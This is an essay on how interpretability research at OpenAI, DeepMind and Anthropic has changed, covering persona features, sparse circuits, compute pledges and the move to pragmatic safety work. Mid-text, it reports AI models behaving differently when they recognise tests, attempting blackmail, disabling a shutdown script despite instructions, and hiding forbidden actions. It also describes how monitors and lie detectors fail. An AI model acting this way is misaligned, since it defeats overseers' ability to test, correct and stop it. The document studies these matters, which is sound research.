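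Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced this effect in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. Some of the features that became more active represented a type of character, or persona. Strengthening or weakening such a feature changed how badly the model behaved. Separate experiments with reinforcement learning gave similar evidence. Ryan Chi found a "bad boy" persona in the written reasoning of o3-mini, another OpenAI model.

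Mossing managed the team and did the interpretability work with Dupré la Tour and Alex Makelov. Makelov had not worked on the 2024 project, but Gao and colleagues had cited his research on autoencoders with Neel Nanda. So OpenAI had apparently gained an interpretability researcher as well as losing several.

The paper used Superalignment's methods for almost exactly the purpose OpenAI had proposed in June 2024. It also came close to Leike's idea of success because it revealed something new about a large model, though not a reward model.

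Other researchers have since confirmed the central finding in models that OpenAI did not make, which makes the 2025 result much more secure. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) covers four open-weight models. In each, training on bad examples strengthened a small set of persona features, and adjusting single features could increase or reduce the misalignment. The researchers traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful acts. Training a model on those pages did not make it misaligned, but training it on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did, so the subject matter alone cannot explain the effect.

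### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers use autoencoders to try to untangle a model after training. Gao's next project was to make a model less tangled to begin with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes how to train such a model.

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. The OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

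To measure whether this had made the models easier to understand, they then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In Python, for example, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave every component a switch and ran a second training process to decide which to turn off, penalizing both mistakes and the number of components left on. A component that is off stays at its average activation. Finally, they counted the connections that remained.

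At the same level of accuracy, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers kept only this circuit, but failed when they removed only this circuit.

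The researchers put their explanation of a second circuit to a harder test. When one Python list is nested inside another, closing both takes two brackets, "]]", instead of one. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted two mistakes. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long inner list should dilute the average until the model uses only one. They then tested the complete model and it made both mistakes, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

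A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers have not been able to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They worked through only three circuits by hand, picking ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. They only partly understood one of these, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. They also say that more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description, in which case no amount of computing power would be enough.

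The researchers also tested a way to apply the method to existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second experiment worked less well, and both experiments used models with only four layers.

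In a post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team conceded that it would probably never train a leading model this way. It mainly hoped to build one fully understandable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. This is ambitious interpretability, research that aims to explain all or nearly all of how a network works. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls it "a very ambitious bet" and says that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning.

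### The team in 2026

OpenAI was still hiring for the team in 2026. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), dated March 7, was for someone to design and carry out a research plan in mechanistic interpretability. It listed an interest in using internal representations to understand model behavior, as in the persona paper, and in engineering models with more understandable representations, as in the sparse one. Companies seldom recruit for a program they are about to close, so the advertisement suggests that OpenAI was not about to close this one, though it doesn't show how much the team produces.

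Mossing may want more practical work than the sparse paper suggests. In *Dan Mossing*, an undated profile for the research training program MATS, he writes that he leads OpenAI's interpretability team and is most interested in "simple, practical" approaches that make models safer.

OpenAI's leaders also looked outside the company for interpretability work. In the summer of 2026, while staff were investigating how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, Altman and others talked with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, more than four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more as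 an independent company selling to several AI developers, and the two companies did not agree on an acquisition.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. OpenAI had thus considered paying billions for a company whose main attraction included a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's own specialists may have been less impressed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an observer who noticed that OpenAI staff outside the field were celebrating Cammarata's October essay, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was fine.

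The November agreement with Goodfire is much smaller than a purchase. Under it, Goodfire's researchers examine models during training to find faults and check alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. All this suggests that Altman valued interpretability more in 2026 than the events of 2024 would imply, and that the in-house team could not do everything he wanted, perhaps because it was too small.

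### A broken program or a lost label

One could argue that the dissolution broke the program. The main evidence is that Superalignment lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years. The departures of Wu, Bills and Saunders within months of one another also support this reading, though less strongly. Some of them may have continued the same kind of work elsewhere, as Leike did in alignment at Anthropic, so the field did not lose every researcher that OpenAI did.

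The other reading is that OpenAI dissolved the team in name only and the research program continued. The supporting evidence is that the GPT-4 paper came out with code other people could use, and the persona research applied the same method to a newer model. Outside researchers later confirmed the persona results.

The agenda survived if its aim was to reverse-engineer language models, since OpenAI was funding one of the most ambitious versions of that work 18 months after Superalignment ended. If the aim was to build ever larger autoencoders until they covered all of GPT-4, the sparse-circuits paper changed course. But Gao and colleagues had scientific reasons for the change. Autoencoders make circuits look simple partly by hiding computation that nobody fully understands, and a sparse model has much less of this computation to hide. Gao had also begun looking into sparse circuits before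 the 2024 paper appeared, according to that paper's list of contributions, so the idea does not look like something a new manager imposed after the dissolution.

There is less sign of Superalignment's larger plan, which was to use interpretability as an independent check on an automated alignment researcher, with a deadline in 2027. The 2025 papers offer methods that might help with such a check, but building one was not the aim of either. One could reasonably argue that the dissolution ended the plan, even though the interpretability research continued.

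For interpretability alone, the second reading is more accurate. The people who left in May 2024 had led Superalignment as a whole, but they had not run the autoencoder experiments. Gao, who had written the training code and knew which ideas to try next, stayed. So did Mossing, who could manage a team. Farhi gave the work some protection in the weeks when it had no leader. OpenAI had nobody in these roles after Chris Olah left in 2020.

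This was partly luck. Only Gao co-wrote both the GPT-4 paper and the sparse-circuits paper. If he had followed Leike to Anthropic, OpenAI would still have had the code and the autoencoders, but it might well have waited years for someone to start the next project, as it did after Circuits.

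## When compute and permission to publish are rationed

The Superalignment team ended publicly, with resignation posts and a company statement, but an interpretability program can also shrink without an announcement. Managers turn down requests for processor time, lend engineers to a product launch, or leave a finished paper in review for months. The team keeps its name, and outsiders may notice only a year later that it publishes less or has moved to smaller models.

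### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of compute to Superalignment is unusual because the company gave a number. The number was less definite than it looked, because OpenAI described the commitment in two ways. At the top of its announcement, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

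OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power could mean that the team would get a fifth of the company's 2023 chips for all four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody told the team which was meant.

The word "secured" is also vague. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that OpenAI met its goal of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States in April 2026 by signing contracts for it. If OpenAI meant the same thing in 2023, the 20% included chips it did not have yet. And because OpenAI promised the compute to "the problem" and expected many teams to contribute, it could count work outside Superalignment toward the 20%.

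Some readers took the pledge to be much bigger. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute it secured over the next four years, which would include everything the fast-growing company added after the announcement.

OpenAI's capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). If a fifth of the 2023 capacity, 0.04 gigawatts, stays fixed while the total triples every year, its share after *t* years is 20% ÷ 3ᵗ. The table uses OpenAI's actual totals and, for 2027, the 12 gigawatts that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) bases on OpenAI's internal forecast.

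| End of year | OpenAI's total | Share if the pledge meant 0.04 GW throughout | Share if it meant 5% a year (0.01 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 12 GW | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Under the newspaper's reading, the commitment would have reached 0.38 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than nine times as much. Even the table overstates the share promised to safety research, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. With that growth, OpenAI could have kept the literal terms of its promise while the share for safety research fell from 20% to 1.2% of its computing power.

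### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got anything close to even the fixed amount, 20% of the 2023 compute. The team had a share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers can ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

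Kahn did not name his sources, and some of them may have been angry with the company. But they risked their jobs or their shares by talking, and Jan Leike had already written under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also said Ilya Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI after that attempt.

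According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This would fit the reading in which OpenAI planned to hold back most of the compute until the fourth year, though it closed the team in the first.

None of these accounts gives a separate figure for interpretability. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas but did not say which ones. The interpretability researchers had enough compute to train their 16-million-entry autoencoder on GPT-4, so they were not the worst off, at least some of the time.

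### How much compute interpretability uses

Some interpretability research needs very little compute. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reuses tools that Google DeepMind had already trained and released. Recording activations for 24 million tokens took about five hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, and working out what activates 1,000 features took another eight. Training new tools takes more compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input. Most single-layer training runs took about three hours on one H200, a newer chip, but trying many settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model, took about 300 hours.

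Covering a whole model takes far more compute and storage. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders at three points in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, which have 26 and 42 layers, and at a few points in a third, larger model. They ran the models on billions of tokens, saved the activations to disk and trained autoencoders of several sizes on them. For the 42-layer model, the activations from 8 billion tokens at one of those points fill about 100 tebibytes. The project saved about 20 pebibytes in total, which Google DeepMind (2024) compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Storing the activations was still at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the models for each new autoencoder.

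The project needed so much compute because it involved so many autoencoders. One with 131,000 dictionary entries could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, a Google design from 2018, or 8 billion tokens in about a day. But Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions that differ only in how many entries are active at once, and the whole project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. The second release, in December 2025, was even larger. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, nearly five times as much as before, and trained over a trillion parameters.

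Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, at the end of 2023. The fifth that OpenAI pledged would be about 20,600. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could have done the arithmetic for the first Gemma Scope in a little over two hours, and 1% of OpenAI's chips could have done it in about two days. These times leave out disk access and failed experiments before the final run. GPT-4 is also surely much larger than the Gemma models, and Superalignment had about 25 people with other projects to run. Even so, OpenAI could have run a very large interpretability program on far less than 20% of its compute.

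A compute shortage changes which questions a team can study, even if no manager tells the researchers to change their agenda. Lieberum and colleagues noted that earlier autoencoder research on modern models had mostly looked at a single layer. Circuits usually run through many layers, so a team with enough compute for only one has to give up tracing circuits.

Managers refuse such requests because the same chips could be used for something else. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and believes that more of it would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue faster. In each year from 2023 to 2025, the company's annualized revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 0.04 gigawatts in the table correspond to about $400 million a year. Moving a few chips from research to ChatGPT would not necessarily earn the average rate, but the figure gives a rough idea of the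 revenue an interpretability team competes with. The team also competes with other research, since only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training.

Companies can reassign researchers as well as chips. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who said that when something at Google underperforms, the usual answer is a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy after the leadership change of August 2026. But during the previous year, the company had already moved most of the original AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other work, including some to projects related to Gemini, its main commercial model. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins and won its leaders a Nobel Prize. If that team could be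 broken up for other priorities, an interpretability team presumably could be too.

### DeepMind's stricter publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. The wait applied to generative AI papers that DeepMind considered strategically sensitive.

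The researchers also said that DeepMind, besides keeping valuable techniques from rivals, had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That should worry interpretability researchers more than the six-month wait, because a large part of their job is finding out what is wrong with models.

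DeepMind responded that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the change the end of an era of openness and doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold so readily again.

There is little public evidence of how strictly DeepMind applied the rules in 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), published in August, describes friction with researchers who had joined to do open-ended science. It cites figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers work. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki thinks the publication rules may have contributed to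 this decline, though the DeepMind employees Nolan interviewed talked about pay, morale, falling behind in the AI race and shares in companies about to go public.

### Whether interpretability papers were affected

None of these accounts names an interpretability paper that DeepMind delayed or blocked. The team has also published important work since the rules changed. It released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and it published an explanation of why autoencoders had disappointed it, even though this was unfavorable to its earlier research.

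This is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders can't count the papers that were never published. A six-month delay is just as hard to detect, since papers seldom include the date they were finished. Counting published papers wouldn't help much either. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has given basic research on tools like autoencoders a lower priority. If DeepMind now publishes fewer autoencoder papers, the reason could be either the researchers' own choice or the reviewers' decisions.

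The model a paper studies may affect its chances of publication more than its field does. Gemma is a family of open-weight models, and a flaw in one of them does Google little harm. A paper about a flaw in Gemini would be much closer to the kind of work DeepMind reportedly held back. Researchers who know this might choose Gemma from the start, leaving reviewers nothing to reject. But the team also used Gemma for the first Gemma Scope, before anyone reported the stricter rules, and open models have the advantage that other people can check the results. Former employees could probably settle whether researchers avoid Gemini because of the rules by describing which projects they never proposed.

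### Why a company pays for science

DeepMind's rules fit a long-standing pattern in other industries. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 scientific papers that American public companies published between 1980 and 2015, and which patents cited each one. If a company's own patents cited its research, the company was presumably using it, and if a rival's patents did, the research had reached the rival.

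The argument behind this, which Arora and colleagues set out formally in a 2020 draft, involves two competing companies. One does research that makes its own products cheaper to develop, but its rival learns from the research as well. An extra unit of research is worth paying for if

*U* > *S* + *C*

Here *U* is what the company saves by using the research itself. It equals the saving per unit of innovation times the amount the company innovates, so a large developer gains more than a small one from the same discovery. *S* is the profit the company loses because the rival innovates more, and *C* is the cost of the research. For an interpretability team at OpenAI, *C* includes what the company could have earned by using the team's chips for something else.

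The data mostly support the argument. Companies were worth more and published more when their own patents used their science, and less on both counts when rivals used it. Leakage has also grown. In 1990 companies' patents cited their own science about as often as rivals' patents did, but by 2015 the rivals' citations were twice as common, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues give Xerox's research center in Palo Alto as an example. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from many of its ideas, but the laser printer alone was valuable enough to Xerox to pay for the center, at least for a time.

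The researchers do not claim to have proved cause and effect, and they studied manufacturers, which probably patent far more of what they learn than AI companies do. They also measure research by counting papers, so a company that keeps doing research but stops publishing would look the same in their data as one that cut its research. The difference is essential for interpretability because a company can reduce *S* and keep *U* by keeping its findings secret.

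OpenAI researchers who studied weight banding admitted in 2021 that interpretability was of little use to people building models. *U* and *S* were then both close to zero, so a company had no commercial reason to pay for the work and no reason to hide it. Both should rise once the research helps to train or monitor products. In the patent data, papers that a company used itself received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies, compared with 0.1 for papers it did not use. If this argument is right, companies will spend more on interpretability as it becomes useful, but publish less of it.

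AI companies still publish a great deal. DeepMind used a great deal of compute on Gemma Scope 2 and gave the results to everyone, which doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction. Autoencoders trained on Gemma do not work on GPT or Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic gain little from them directly. Most of the benefit probably goes to university researchers, who don't sell a competing chatbot and may discover something DeepMind can use. Publishing also helps a company recruit scientists. *S* is therefore small here, and *U* may be larger than it looks.

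A company can also benefit when its rivals use its safety methods, because regulators may restrict every developer if one rival's model causes a disaster. *S* could therefore be negative. This might be why OpenAI published the persona features it found in GPT-4o, and why Anthropic revealed that Claude had recognized tests without mentioning it. Both findings were unflattering to the company's own product, so a simple model of lost sales would not predict their publication, though publishing them may have earned the companies some trust.

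The labs are more guarded about the internals of their commercial models. OpenAI's public viewer left out nearly all of the GPT-4 features, and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This fits the inequality but only weakly supports it, since privacy, security or lack of time could produce the same pattern.

Research that uses a model's internals to improve its training, as Goodfire is trying to do, will be a harder test because a rival could copy such a method and sell a better model within months. If Arora and colleagues are right about what drives companies, papers on these methods should become scarce first, while papers on detecting deception or other dangerous behavior keep appearing.

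## When the team stays but its goals change

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both kept their interpretability teams through 2025 and 2026, but the teams changed their goals. Each had hoped to explain all or nearly all of how a network works. DeepMind's researchers announced in December 2025 that they had given up that goal to work on specific safety problems, and Anthropic's researchers described a similar change a year later. Both teams published their reasons, so outsiders can ask how much of the change came from the research and how much from the company.

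### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a progress update from that period, the team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and do more basic science on them. The researchers judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations and how few dictionary entries it used. New designs improved these numbers, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a slightly lower error would let a researcher do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

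The team then tried using autoencoders for the practical task of telling from a model's activations whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described this work in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Some prompts used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The researchers wanted a detector that would also work on unfamiliar jailbreaks, so they tested it on ones left out of its training data.

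They compared two kinds of detector. A linear probe multiplies every number in the list of activations, *x*, by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*

Training chooses the weights so that harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The autoencoder-based detector adds up the amounts, *f*, of a few dictionary entries instead:

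score = *v*₁*f*₁ + *v*₂*f*₂ + … + *v*ₖ*f*ₖ + *c*

Here *k* is much smaller than *n*, which the team expected would make the detector more reliable on new data. Suppose the harmful prompts in the training set are longer than the harmless ones. A linear probe with thousands of adjustable weights could easily learn to detect length. A detector limited to a few entries, each standing for a recognizable concept, should have to rely on something like "asks how to make a weapon", which would still work on short prompts.

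The linear probe was nearly perfect, and the autoencoder-based detector did worse. This doesn't show that autoencoders do worse on every task, because a nearly perfect probe leaves little room for another method to beat it. But the team had expected autoencoders to have an advantage in this kind of test, and afterwards it was less confident in its argument for expecting one.

Smith and colleagues also listed known faults in autoencoders that could explain the result. An entry with a clear meaning often fails to activate on text that fits it. Sometimes a more specific entry activates instead, a problem called feature absorption. If the "weapon" entry doesn't activate on some requests for weapons, a detector that depends on it will miss them, while a linear probe can still use all the activations.

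A second study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), mostly by researchers at MIT, found much the same thing on many datasets. It compared autoencoder-based probes with logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. The autoencoder-based probes did worse on average under every set of conditions the researchers tried. Simple methods also turned out to be about as good at exposing badly labeled data and misleading correlations, which had at first seemed to be a strength of autoencoders.

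The MIT researchers knew that other groups had successfully used autoencoders to remove bias from a classifier, find bad features in a model that scores answers, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Each study looked closely at one example, and the studies varied in how carefully they compared autoencoders with simpler methods. DeepMind's team later cited another partial exception, in which autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though simpler methods did better when all the text was in English.

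Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Two trainees supervised by DeepMind researchers were studying hallucinations when they came across features that seemed to activate on a person or thing only if the model could recall facts about it. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise have declined, or decline a question it could have answered. A linear probe could hardly have found this, because researchers have to choose a concept before training a probe to detect it.

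The team therefore gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them. It judged autoencoders useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. The MIT researchers were slightly more positive in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*. They wrote that pursuing a more ambitious version of autoencoders was still reasonable, as long as nobody took that to mean the current ones were great.

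### The pragmatic program

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced a general method based on this experience. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. A project starts from a smaller goal that would help, called a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers can't study future models, so they choose a proxy task, something they can measure in a current model that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. Then they try the simplest methods first.

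The team's main example was work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for bad behavior on a model called Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well in them. Lindsey's group recorded its activations on one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and took the difference, *v*. It then subtracted some multiple of *v* while the model was running:

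*x*′ = *x* − *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved in about 8% of cases when its activations contained less of the "test" direction. Autoencoders did no better, although in 2024 the DeepMind researchers would have expected them to make such a change easier.

The 8% calls for caution because subtracting *v* could have caused the misbehavior rather than revealed it, if *v* contained something related to bad behavior as well as the idea of a test. DeepMind's researchers raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. They also reported that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviors tested. The result therefore depends on which direction the researchers choose, and someone who wanted to find misbehavior could keep trying directions until one produced it.

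Sometimes the simplest method is to read what the model writes and change the prompt, without examining its internals. In another experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve math problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning, which seemed confused about whether finishing the problems mattered more. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that he had thought the behavior might be a danger sign, but that his manager had always thought it was boring and was right.

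The explanation may not cover every model. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's researchers could not investigate because OpenAI does not release those models' weights.

The program also changes how the team does curiosity-driven research. Researchers may explore without a proxy task, but after a set time, ideally two weeks, they are supposed to stop and look for a task that shows they have found something real. The evidence should make sense to someone outside interpretability. Showing that changing a model's activations makes it attempt blackmail more often is better evidence than showing that a feature appears to mean "test".

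A proxy task can also mislead researchers. The DeepMind announcement describes a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning includes a thought like "I should lie now". It would do well on easy cases and miss a model that was deceiving people more carefully. *Balancing Rigor and Utility: A Review of A Pragmatic Vision*, which supports the program, treats this as the program's main risk, because the harder researchers work to improve a score, the less the score may have to do with the original goal. DeepMind's answer is to keep checking whether the task still serves the goal and to replace it when it doesn't. That is sensible, but it relies on the judgment of people who have already spent months on the task.

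### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The results on autoencoders are good evidence that the team had a scientific reason for changing its goals. The team made a prediction, tested it and published what it found. It also gave technical reasons for doubting that anyone would soon explain a whole network. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, and larger ones keep finding new concepts. When a researcher removes one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, so the part looks less important than it was. Models also now reason at length and use tools, so explaining how a model produces a single word covers very little of what it does.

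The timing also supports this. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile of the team's leader, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. That was more than a year before the announcement and about two years before Google DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026, so the leadership change can't have caused his pessimism.

People outside the company had reached similar conclusions, though some had ties to it. The MIT paper had two co-authors from DeepMind, and Josh Engels, who hosts the paper's code, was an author of Google DeepMind's new program by December 2025. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide to the field by an outside commentator, describes 2024 and 2025 as a time of disappointment, when teams mapping the same model got different results and features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague. The commentator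 thinks the field has since become exciting again, with a wider range of techniques.

These findings justify doing less work on autoencoders, but whether to favor problems that researchers can make progress on soon in general also depends on how much time the team thinks it has. According to Wiblin's summary of the 2025 interview, Nanda doubted that anyone could reach a deep and reliable understanding of AI before competition pushed companies to deploy systems as capable as people. So competition among AI companies, including Google, shaped the agenda.

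The new agenda also brings the team closer to Google's products. Its researchers have read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training to look for odd behavior, and some of their findings went into the model's safety report. They saw the model show some awareness of being tested and signs of frustration, such as the line "My trust in reality is fading". An outside group could not have done this work without the same records. Google benefits from the work and has little reason to want the team to change back, though that doesn't show that the team changed direction to please the company.

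### Amodei's goal for 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more optimistic. In his April 2025 essay, a month after DeepMind published its negative results, he wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability" and aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted a test that worked like a medical scan. Developers would check a finished model for signs of deception, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and other faults, train it further to address what they found, and then scan it again.

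Amodei based this on Anthropic's results with autoencoders and circuits. The company had also tried a small version of the scan. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei considered this practical experience rather than proof, and said the methods still had to work at a larger scale.

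The two companies looked at much the same evidence and drew opposite conclusions. DeepMind's team asked whether autoencoders beat simpler methods at a particular job, while Amodei asked how much more researchers could see inside a model than a year earlier, when nobody could identify millions of concepts or follow a model's steps at all. Both views were reasonable, but only DeepMind's question could produce evidence against autoencoders.

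The 2027 goal was several years earlier than the date by which Amodei would bet on a reliable scan. It was probably based on his forecast for AI rather than for interpretability, since he thought it would be unacceptable not to understand extremely powerful systems. A company can set a goal it will probably miss if the alternative is worse, but its research team then has a strong reason to choose work that will help by the deadline.

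The goal Amodei set was also narrower than the team's own agenda, because someone can detect a fault in a network without explaining the whole network. When Anthropic's researchers later moved away from seeking a full account of how models work, they did not necessarily abandon his goal.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that the Anthropic team had changed its priorities over the past year. The team had previously concentrated on a long-term effort to understand models completely by breaking them into components and describing how the components work together. It now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

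One reason he gives is that Anthropic has incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation led it to act. The team has contributed to several investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

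Another reason is Anthropic's worry that models like Mythos 5.2 do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes black-box monitoring less reliable. Lindsey points out that OpenAI reported a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The team also wants to predict what training will do. Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Interpretability might show whether the model has learned a general principle or a habit that applies only to the training examples.

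These are all reasons to do more practical work. Lindsey also gives a reason to do less of the older kind, since a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating activations into ordinary language is going better. In December 2025, the team published one tool for this, Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Natural language autoencoders, which helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests, came later.

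Anthropic has started running monitors built on tools of this kind in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, criticizes them more sharply, arguing that nobody can trace which part of an activation led a natural language autoencoder to a particular explanation, and that the explanation might describe thoughts the model never had. A company could accept the first problem if the monitor caught enough bad behavior. The second is worse, because investigators might blame an incident on a motive the monitored model never had.

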